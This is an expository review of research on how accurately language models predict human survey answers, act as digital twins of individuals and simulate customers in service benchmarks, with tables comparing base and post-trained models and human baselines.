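The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and scores generally rose with model size, so newer models may score higher than 40.80.

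Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it was allowed to reason before answering, while o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes predictions too rational to match people who answer by instinct. That would fit GPT-4o's predictions about gambles, but the score changes here are small and go in both directions.

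Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), than with scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer (0.71). A model's knowledge may therefore be a better guide than its popularity to how accurately it forecasts people's answers, though eight models are too few to be sure of the difference.

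The leading models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes, and worse on choices between gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of how funny jokes are. Hu and colleagues think alignment training may stop models from simulating people whose attitudes it discourages.

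This is a plausible account of the manipulators and conspiracy believers, but it fits the jokes less well. Visitors to a joke-recommendation website rated the jokes, and their sense of humour may be hard to predict. The breakdown by dataset also covers only five models, all post-trained, so it can't show whether their base versions would have done better. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so post-training doesn't always prevent a model from accurately predicting attitudes that raters might dislike.

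### Where people agree and where they don't

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by its maximum possible value. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the options are equally popular.

Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and reached zero when the entropy of people's answers was about 0.8. Above that level, post-training lowered scores. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942 for averages over groups of questions, but results for single questions vary much more.

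Entropy can reach 0.8 even when one answer is much more common than the others. If 75% of people choose one of two options and 25% the other, it is 0.81. With four options at 55, 25, 15 and 5%, it is 0.80. The answers of the airline's customers, split 50, 30 and 20%, have an entropy of 0.94, well inside the range where post-training usually hurts.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different goals of pretraining and RLHF, but part of it would appear regardless of how much information the models had about people. Suppose one model gives 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question, and another always gives 80% to the more popular answer. If people split 95/5, the total variation distance is 0.45 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. If people split 55/45, the distances are 0.05 and 0.25.

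The 50/50 model does better on the divided question even though it has no information about that question. The other model's overconfidence is still an error, and post-trained models seem to make it too. But the base models' advantage on divided questions doesn't prove that they have learned how opinion divides.

A mediation analysis by Hu and colleagues estimates how much of post-training's effect on the score comes from lower entropy in the model's predictions. One regression estimates how post-training changes entropy, and another relates the score to both post-training and entropy. Post-training lowered entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy corresponded to 15.60 points, so the lower entropy reduced the score by 1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures). Everything else about post-training added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

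The researchers attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction-following. However, the measurement method changed along with the type of model, so the analysis can't separate the benefit of post-training from the benefit of asking for percentages.

### Why large post-trained models come out ahead

Post-training hurt the smaller models in SimBench and helped most of the larger ones:

| | Parameters | Base | Post-trained |
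|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| | 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| | 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| | 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| | 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| | 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |

To state accurate percentages, a model has to know something about the population and express that knowledge as numbers. Small models may fail at the second step. Large base models know a great deal too, but the method used for them may not elicit that knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter one, though it is unlikely to know less about people.

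A base model's result can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B questions from Pew's polls and told it which demographic group to answer for. When the prompt presented the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.138. When the prompt told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, the distance was 0.209, worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. A half-completed questionnaire is a more natural text for a base model to continue than an instruction.

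Suh and colleagues also gave base models five worked examples and asked them to write out percentages. On the Pew questions, all four models did worse with this method than with letter probabilities and the questionnaire prompt. This supports Hu and colleagues' decision to use a different method for each kind of model, and means that no single method in these studies is fair to both kinds.

When Suh and colleagues did use one method for both, letter probabilities, the base model won easily:

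| Wasserstein distance, lower is better | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The base model barely beat a uniform guess, so the main finding is the chat version's poor performance. Suh and colleagues say that the chat version put a high probability on a particular letter, such as "A". After they trained both versions on survey data, the two were almost equal on the Pew questions, at 0.106 and 0.109. The chat version had probably kept much of the information needed to predict opinion, even though its letter probabilities before that training didn't reflect it.

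These results are compatible with SimBench's. Post-training can make a model a worse respondent, because its own answers bunch together, while making a large model better at estimating how other people would answer. Neither study shows how well a large base model could forecast opinion with the best prompt.

### Which training stage changes the score

SimBench includes OLMo 2 models saved after successive stages of training. The method changes after the base model, but all the later checkpoints output stated percentages, so they can be compared with each other directly.

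| Parameters | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The score fell after supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes. Some of the drop may come from the switch to stated percentages, which a newly fine-tuned model might handle badly. DPO, the preference-training stage, then lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the others by 30 and 8.5. The last stage, which rewards correct answers on checkable tasks, changed the score by less than two points at every size.

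Preference training improved the forecasts of the two larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model's 30-point gain probably came mainly from getting better at following the instruction to give sensible percentages, since comparisons between chatbot replies are unlikely to have taught it that much about public opinion. Preference training also made the stories written by the OLMo 2 model of that size less varied, so the same stage can narrow a model's writing and improve its estimates of how much people disagree.

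The result comes from one model family, and the smallest model showed the opposite effect. But it counts against a general claim that preference training makes survey predictions worse. That claim has better support when a model has to answer as a respondent.

### Errors about particular groups

A model that predicts a whole population's answers well can still predict the answers of groups within it poorly. In SimBench, the five best models scored an average of 9.91 points lower when predicting people with a given level of religious practice than when predicting the whole population. The drop was about 5 points for groups defined by politics or religious affiliation, 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so typical drops are probably smaller.

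Some errors in matching particular groups exist before preference training. All nine models in the study by Santurkar and colleagues, including the base models, poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. All four base models tested by Suh and colleagues predicted Republicans' answers to the Pew questions less accurately than Democrats'. For Llama 3 70B, the distance between predicted and actual answers was 0.174 for Republicans and 0.118 for Democrats. Raters' preferences may widen such gaps, but they can't be the only cause.

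In recent tests at Pew Research Center, Smith and colleagues compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of real people (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). They conclude that the twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Black adults and, again, Republicans. A chapter of their report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

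Both of these distortions can arise when a model gives the most likely answer too often. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If every simulated person gives the most likely answer for their party, support is 100% among Democrats and zero among Republicans. The typicality formula produces a milder version of this effect. When α equals β, it squares the original probabilities and rescales them, which turns 70% and 40% into 84% and 31%. The gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 54, even though the model started with the right shares.

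Simulated answers can also understate the differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a digital-twin system called THESEUS that pulled every party group towards an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in such results. The direction of the error still matters, because a correction that shrinks group differences would reduce the distortion that Pew found but worsen this one.

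THESEUS did well on familiar questions. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. A model's training data may include many polls about presidential approval, and reproducing their results would be enough to get the familiar questions right.

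Increasing the synthetic sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Two large samples from the same simulator can therefore agree closely and still be wrong about people. The usual margin of error measures only how much a result would vary between samples, so it would make the larger sample look far more trustworthy than it is.

An earlier Verasight test, described in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found errors within four points for the whole population on common political questions, but errors averaging 10 points for subgroups and reaching 30 for the smallest ones. Some of the subgroup error comes from the human poll, because a subgroup of only 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

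Elections avoid the problem of uncertain human figures because the votes are counted. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Polling averages from the same day also missed, by 6.4 points. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. With only 14 races, the 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

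### What "90%" means in a product survey

Companies also use synthetic respondents to test products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Esomar, a market-research association, issued guidance in 2025 for buyers of synthetic data. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, report in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that simulated consumers achieved 90% of human test–retest reliability.

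The researchers used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated ideas for personal-care products from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to buy them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same ideas while playing consumers with matching demographic details. When asked directly for a number, the models usually gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most real people gave 4 or 5. The models' ratings therefore varied too little, but they were lower than people's and showed no positivity bias.

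Maier and colleagues then had the models reply in words, such as "I'd probably buy it". A separate program compared each reply with five reference statements, one for each rating, and turned the similarities into probabilities. To compare the results with people's ratings, the researchers added up the shares from 1 to 5 and subtracted the largest gap between the two running totals from 1. With GPT-4o, similarity measured this way rose from 0.26 for direct ratings to 0.88 for written replies.

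Part of that improvement comes from the conversion. Even if every simulated consumer wrote the same sentence, the program would spread it over several ratings. A realistic spread of ratings therefore doesn't prove that the simulated consumers' written answers varied realistically.

The 90% is a separate result, about how well the simulated ratings matched people's on which products they like more, not the share of simulated answers that were right. The researchers averaged the human ratings and the simulated ratings for each product, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. They also split the human respondents into random halves and calculated the correlation between the halves. The first correlation, averaged over 2,000 random splits, was 90% of the second. For example, if the correlation between the human halves were 0.70, the correlation between the simulated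 and human averages would be 0.63.

A simulator can also score above 100%. Sampling noise lowers the correlation between the two human halves, because each half had only 75 to 200 people and the products' true averages were close together. A simulator that gave every product's true average would correlate with one human half at the square root of the correlation between halves. In the example, that is 0.84, or 120% of the supposed ceiling.

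A further test shows that a model can reproduce the spread of human ratings without ranking products well. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt, the similarity between its ratings and the human ones was 0.91, and its average rating across products was 4.0, the same as in the human data. But its score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%. Since most real products got similar ratings, a model could match the distribution by giving every product generally positive ratings, which would not help a company decide which one to launch.

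For that reason, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) distinguishes between matching individual respondents, matching overall shares and preserving the relationships a researcher wants to study, and ties the choice among them to the intended use. Maier and colleagues' simulated consumers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but differences by gender and region less well. They also exaggerated the differences between products, rating unattractive ones lower than people did.

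The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so the purchase-intent results may overstate how well the method would work on new products. They also tried the method with new reference statements on a second question, how relevant the product idea was. Gemini reached 82% of the human benchmark, but the respondents and products were the same as before.

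## Predicting particular people

A poll of digital twins can give the right result even if no twin answers like the person it represents. Suppose four airline customers rate a flight from 1 to 7, and three firms each build a twin of every customer:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Mean | Correlation with customers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | | |
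| Reversed twins | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Uniform twins | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | undefined | 0.75 |
| Cheerful twins | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average miss divided by 6, the length of the scale. The reversed twins give the same set of ratings as the customers, so they would score perfectly on any measure that compares only distributions. But an airline that used them to decide whom to compensate would compensate its two happiest customers. The uniform twins come closest to the individual ratings, although they don't distinguish between customers. The cheerful twins rank the customers perfectly but rate the flight two points too high.

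To test whether a twin copies a particular person, researchers have to compare each of its answers with that person's own answer. They also need separate measures of how close the twins' answers are to people's answers and how well they reflect differences between people, because twins can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Twins built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS) and a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make a twin, the researchers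 put a participant's interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

The first version of this study is the source of the 85% score, relative to people's own consistency, that Stanford HAI reports for the GSS. In 2026 the researchers reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported simple baselines, which make such scores easier to judge:

| | GSS accuracy | Divided by self-agreement | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
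|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Sample's most common answer (average choice in games) | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Twin given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Twin given interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Twin given survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.29 |
| Twin given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

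The interview-based twins' 87% is less impressive given that guessing the most common answer scores 75% after the adjustment. In raw accuracy, these twins close half the gap between guessing the most common answer and people's agreement with themselves, and twins with both kinds of data close two-thirds. That is still a real gain, and demographics alone provide almost none of it.

Park and colleagues compared every GSS question with every interview question and removed 27 of the 177 GSS questions as near-duplicates, so the gain doesn't come from questions the interviewer had already asked. Keeping those 27 would have raised the interview-based twins' accuracy to 72.4%. In their interviews, participants still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time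 student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor.

In the economic games, no type of twin predicted people's choices clearly better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

The personality results show that a high correlation can be misleading. Twins given only demographics had an average correlation of 0.73 with their participants, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if everyone had been given the sample's average score on each trait. The correlation is calculated across the five traits within each person, so if most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a twin that follows this pattern will correlate well with nearly everybody. Adding interview and survey data raised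 the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47, so the twins with more data captured something about individuals.

More data about a person doesn't always help much. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1%. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which models predicted how 54 people would respond to new hypothetical situations, for example in healthcare policy. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8 to 63.1%, but more rounds of interviews lowered another model's from 61.8 to 59.0%. The best model reached 68.6%, compared with 85.7% for participants answering again two weeks later.

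Three researchers on the larger study later co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results when they asked twins about unfamiliar subjects. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, collected in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours per person. The questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known biases in judgment. Each twin's prompt included all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters.

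The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. Altogether, 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They gave each twin the same questions as its human counterpart, in the same experimental condition, and calculated accuracy as in the airline table. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the human's answer and the twin's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

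| GPT-4.1 given | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 for random answers. Adding all the personal data raised the model's accuracy by only 0.014 over an empty persona, and had no statistically significant advantage over using demographics. The data helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was 0.197, which corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. If a researcher used such twins to make a human survey more precise through prediction-powered inference, 100 human answers would give about the same precision as 104 without the twins.

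The gap between accuracy and correlation was especially large for a question about feeling a lack of control. Full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each twin is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

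Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Its temperature was set to zero, which makes it nearly always choose its most probable answer. Summarizing each person's data to a tenth of its length worked about as well as using all of it.

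The researchers also built twins with Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and these did worse than the GPT-based twins. They say the cause may be the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, their own formatting or the unfamiliar tasks. Yet Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people better than its starting model on laboratory tasks outside its training set, with an average d of 0.28. Training a model to continue a person's series of choices in an experiment may not help it infer their opinion of luxury handbags from a personality test, because the two tasks require different skills.

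*Science Advances* published the twin study in 2026. Scimex's news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the same study, and a *Science News* article, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), appears to as well. Neither is independent evidence that twins fail.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked the twins to predict. Both teams also tested gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional machine-learning method that learns from other participants' answers to the same question. Its performance roughly shows how much the personal data reveal about the answer.

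In Park and colleagues' study, the trees reached 72.6% on the GSS, matching the best twins and well above the 59.3% from guessing the most common answer. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation between the trees' predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29, even after training on 650 participants. Someone's church attendance and views on abortion provide a lot of information about their other GSS answers. The Twin-2K-500 answers contain much less information about whether someone would share a particular headline, so even a very good model would have had trouble predicting it.

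Peng and colleagues' twins were given no human answers to the new questions, but their correlation still matched that of trees trained on about 180 participants. Their accuracy matched that of trees trained on only about 75.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, and its GSS accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% when it also had each person's interview and survey data. A version trained and tested with only demographics reached 62.2%. This training therefore helped much more when the model also had detailed information about the person.

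Some of the remaining difference may be due to the choice of model, since Peng and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5. Running it on their 164 outcomes would show how much.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. They preregistered the outcomes but not these explanations. Three of the five overlap with narrowing, positivity bias or normative bias.

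The twins showed insufficient individuation, which is a form of narrowing. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to those of a model given no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of their human counterparts (0.252).

Some of this low variation would occur even with ideal predictions, because they leave out whatever the personal data can't explain. If their correlation with people's answers were 0.29, they would vary only 29% as much as people do. Low variation is therefore acceptable in a forecast of one person's answer, but it makes a simulated sample inaccurate because the sample needs to include unusual answers too.

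Better data about each person reduced the narrowing in simulated answers. Park and colleagues found that on the General Social Survey, the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 twins given only demographics varied 70% as much as people's, while those of twins given interviews and survey answers varied 87% as much. The older GPT-4o showed little narrowing even with demographics alone, so newer models don't necessarily give more varied answers. Claude twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with their own participant 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Those given only demographics agreed with their participant 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

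Stereotyping is harder to classify because it makes members of a group too similar but can push groups too far apart, so the overall spread may shrink or grow. Peng and colleagues' full twins were closer to twins based on demographics (0.132) than to the actual people (0.252). In a study of hidden fees, twins of liberals exaggerated liberals' support for regulation. The richest Claude twins did better here too, agreeing with the person more often than with the demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 percentage points.

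Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the study by Peng and colleagues, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This difference doesn't show whether twins are too nice, too alike or too rational. The model may not be the only cause, since in Park and colleagues' data, people's consistency with their own earlier answers also differed by 3.5 points between education groups. Twins that favour middling answers will also match moderates better than anyone else.

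The ideological biases overlap only partly with positivity bias. Twins gave socially desirable answers more often than their human counterparts, and were more likely to describe people as fair and trustworthy and to support paying taxes to improve healthcare. But their answers also favored technology over human ideas, which is not positivity bias, even if both come from the same training. Twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms, rated online targeting as less intrusive, and gave creative ideas lower ratings because they came from humans.

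Even the models' excessive trust in people depended on the information they were given. On an index of trust in others from −1 to 1, Park and colleagues' participants scored −0.16. Twins given demographics scored higher, at −0.02, but twins given interviews scored lower, at −0.24. An interview may bring up enough bad experiences to make a model overstate how wary the person is.

Hyper-rationality is normative bias, and it includes the excessive knowledge that Aher and colleagues had noticed in simulated crowds. The twins showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than people did. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose the similar but better one. Peng and colleagues also mention the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, but neither the twins nor the human participants showed it, so it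 isn't evidence of a difference between them.

In other cases, the twins matched published findings instead of the people they represented. When one option was preselected, human participants tended to keep it when choosing an energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. The twins showed the opposite pattern, with a strong bias toward the default for organ donation, the subject of a famous paper on defaults. Reminding human participants to think about accuracy did not reliably make them less willing to share false headlines relative to true ones, but it did work on the twins, as earlier studies would predict.

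The same model can be too nice in one economic game and too selfish in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, 98% of Park and colleagues' demographic twins cooperated, compared with 64% of participants. In a public goods game, where players put money into a shared pot but each earns most by keeping it, the twins contributed 56% of their money and participants contributed 74%. Interviews and survey answers lowered cooperation to 70%, close to the human figure, but left contributions at 56%. Averaged over all five games, the richer data did not reduce hyper-rationality.

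### Persona prompts and individual choices

Twins usually draw on hundreds of answers. Binz and colleagues tested the much shorter persona prompts that many researchers use. They added an imaginary interview to the start of some Psych-201 transcripts, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. They measured whether this helped a model predict that person's choices.

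The effect was close to zero, ranging from a d of −0.02 (a slight loss) for the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B to 0.02 (a slight gain) for the Llama 3.1 70B base model. It was similarly small in base and post-trained models, and in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

Each transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, so this test measures what a persona adds to a record of behaviour. If the transcript shows someone taking the risky option 20 times, being told that the person is 35 would do little to improve a model's prediction. A persona might help more in predicting a person's first choice, or their survey answers when the model has no other information about them.

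These results are compatible with studies in which personas improve predictions about groups. Suppose half of an airline's passengers are business travellers, of whom 40% are patient, and the other half are leisure travellers, of whom 60% are. A model that doesn't know each passenger's type gives everyone a 50% chance of being patient, which is 10 points off for each group. Telling it the type can remove that error. But the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to what each passenger actually does rises only from 50% to 51%, because most of the variation is between passengers of the same type, and the persona contains no information about that.

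Conversely, Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still distort the population, because small errors in the same direction add up. Even their best prompted twins exaggerated how strongly attitudes correlate. The average correlation between two GSS answers, ignoring its sign, was 0.21 among these twins and 0.12 among participants. In the five experiments, the twins also overestimated treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9.

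### What these failures say about preference training

The failures of digital twins are weak evidence against preference training, because the main twin studies don't include a base model for comparison. Peng and colleagues use "base LLM" to mean the model without personal data. In their main tests this was GPT-4.1, which had already been through post-training. They list human feedback, the training text and the system prompt as possible sources of the ideological biases, but they can't distinguish between these sources with their data.

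Preference training doesn't explain all of the failure. The decision trees, which had no preference training, also predicted Peng and colleagues' outcomes poorly. In Psych-201, persona prompts helped base models as little as post-trained ones, so post-training can't explain why the prompts failed to help. Preference training is a more plausible cause of the excessive trust and the socially desirable answers, but training on correct answers, or just the models' broad knowledge, could make twins too well informed.

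The evidence that post-training harms predictions of individuals is stronger when the model has a record of their choices, because Binz and colleagues directly compared base and post-trained models on that task. It is still unclear whether post-training also harms predictions based on interviews or questionnaires. This would be fairly easy to test with the shorter summaries that worked about as well as Peng and colleagues' full data. Researchers could give the same summaries to an open base model and to versions saved immediately before and after preference training, then compare the probabilities each assigns to people's actual answers.

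## Simulated users compared with real users

A digital twin only has to answer a fixed set of questions, but a simulated customer also has to choose what to tell the agent, when to say it and how to react to mistakes. Each choice affects what the agent does next. To measure how closely models match people in this role, two studies had people play the customers in τ-bench, the collection of customer-service tasks.

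Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups worked through all 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 models then played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so only the person or model playing the customer changed.

*Lost in Simulation* covers fewer tasks but a wider range of people. The researchers chose 18 shop tasks of varying difficulty and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant completed four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

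### Politeness and other habits

Both studies counted how many of the customer's turns contained words such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry":

| Turns with a polite word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o, all tasks | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, 50 tasks | 11% | 44% |
| *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o, 18 tasks | 19.9% | 39.2% |

Counting words doesn't distinguish warm thanks from an irritated "please just fix it". But Zhou and colleagues also used a separate program that classifies turns by formality, and it classed 70% of simulated turns as formal, compared with 52% of people's. In *Lost in Simulation*, the share of polite turns ranged only from 15.6% to 24.0% across the groups of people, and the simulated customers were more polite than every group, so national differences in manners don't explain the gap either.

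People also wrote shorter turns. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of people's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to GPT-4o's three, partly because the agent failed to find the person's account at first. *Lost in Simulation* found a much smaller difference in length, averaging 13.4 words per turn for simulated customers and about 12.5 for Americans, so wordiness is a less consistent problem than politeness.

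Other habits vary from model to model. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' messages, did so in only 3.0%. GPT-4o also changed its approach, with phrases such as "on second thought", more often than people did, while GPT-5-mini did so less often.

The scores that make up the User-Sim Index show the same pattern. These are the best results that any of the 31 simulators achieved on each type of behaviour, next to the scores of the human groups when compared with each other:

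| | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 60.8 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 88.9 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 88.1 | 93.5 |

Four different models share the top scores for the individual types of behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest score on the whole index, 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The best model for each type of behaviour scores within ten points of people, except on style, where the gap is 27 points.

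Newer models aren't reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the later Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.4. Claude Sonnet fell from 66.0 in version 3.5 to 62.0 in version 4. OpenAI's models improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Outsiders can't tell how much of each change comes from post-training because they don't have the base versions.

### Anger and indifference

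Studies with role-players are poorly suited to studying anger because the participants had no money or luggage at stake, and so had little reason to lose their temper. On the 50 tasks for which Zhou and colleagues give this figure, words such as "frustrated" or "ugh" appeared in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o could even be too dramatic. For example, it wondered whether it was "cursed with bad luck today" when an agent couldn't find its account.

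Records of real customers avoid this problem. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three months of logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. The logs show what these people watched, liked, searched for and bought, and what they wrote to customer service. In the resulting benchmark, OmniBehavior, a model receives a person's profile and history and has to predict what that person did next.

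In the customer-service chats, real users often wrote strongly negative messages, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. Real users typically wrote things like "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", and the models typically wrote "could you", "I would like" and "may I ask". A language model labelled the sentiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The measured gap may well be an underestimate, because the researchers had removed hate speech and other harmful content from the logs.

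The models could write as angry customers when the conversation was already angry. In one chat, a customer whose electric comb hadn't arrived had threatened to get the shop fined. The customer's next message only asked whether the comb still hadn't been shipped since 22 September. Nine of the 11 models wrote a harsher message that threatened a complaint or a report, while Gemini 3 Flash began with "Sorry". One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that models have more trouble starting an argument than continuing one.

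Simulators such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash also overestimated engagement by 40 to 60%. Among real users, fewer than 10% of the recorded opportunities led to a like, a purchase or a similar action. Narrowing can't explain this error, because doing nothing is by far the most common response, and a model that leaned too heavily on common responses would predict too little engagement. Positivity bias would explain it, but so would a tendency to answer yes, since the researchers asked questions such as whether the user would like a video.

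### Users who resemble one another

OmniBehavior's overall score is the average of six scores for different kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest among the models, at 44.55. Three human annotators scored 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, using the same kind of records. The annotators were strangers guessing what a user did, so their score is not a human ceiling based on how consistently people agree with themselves.

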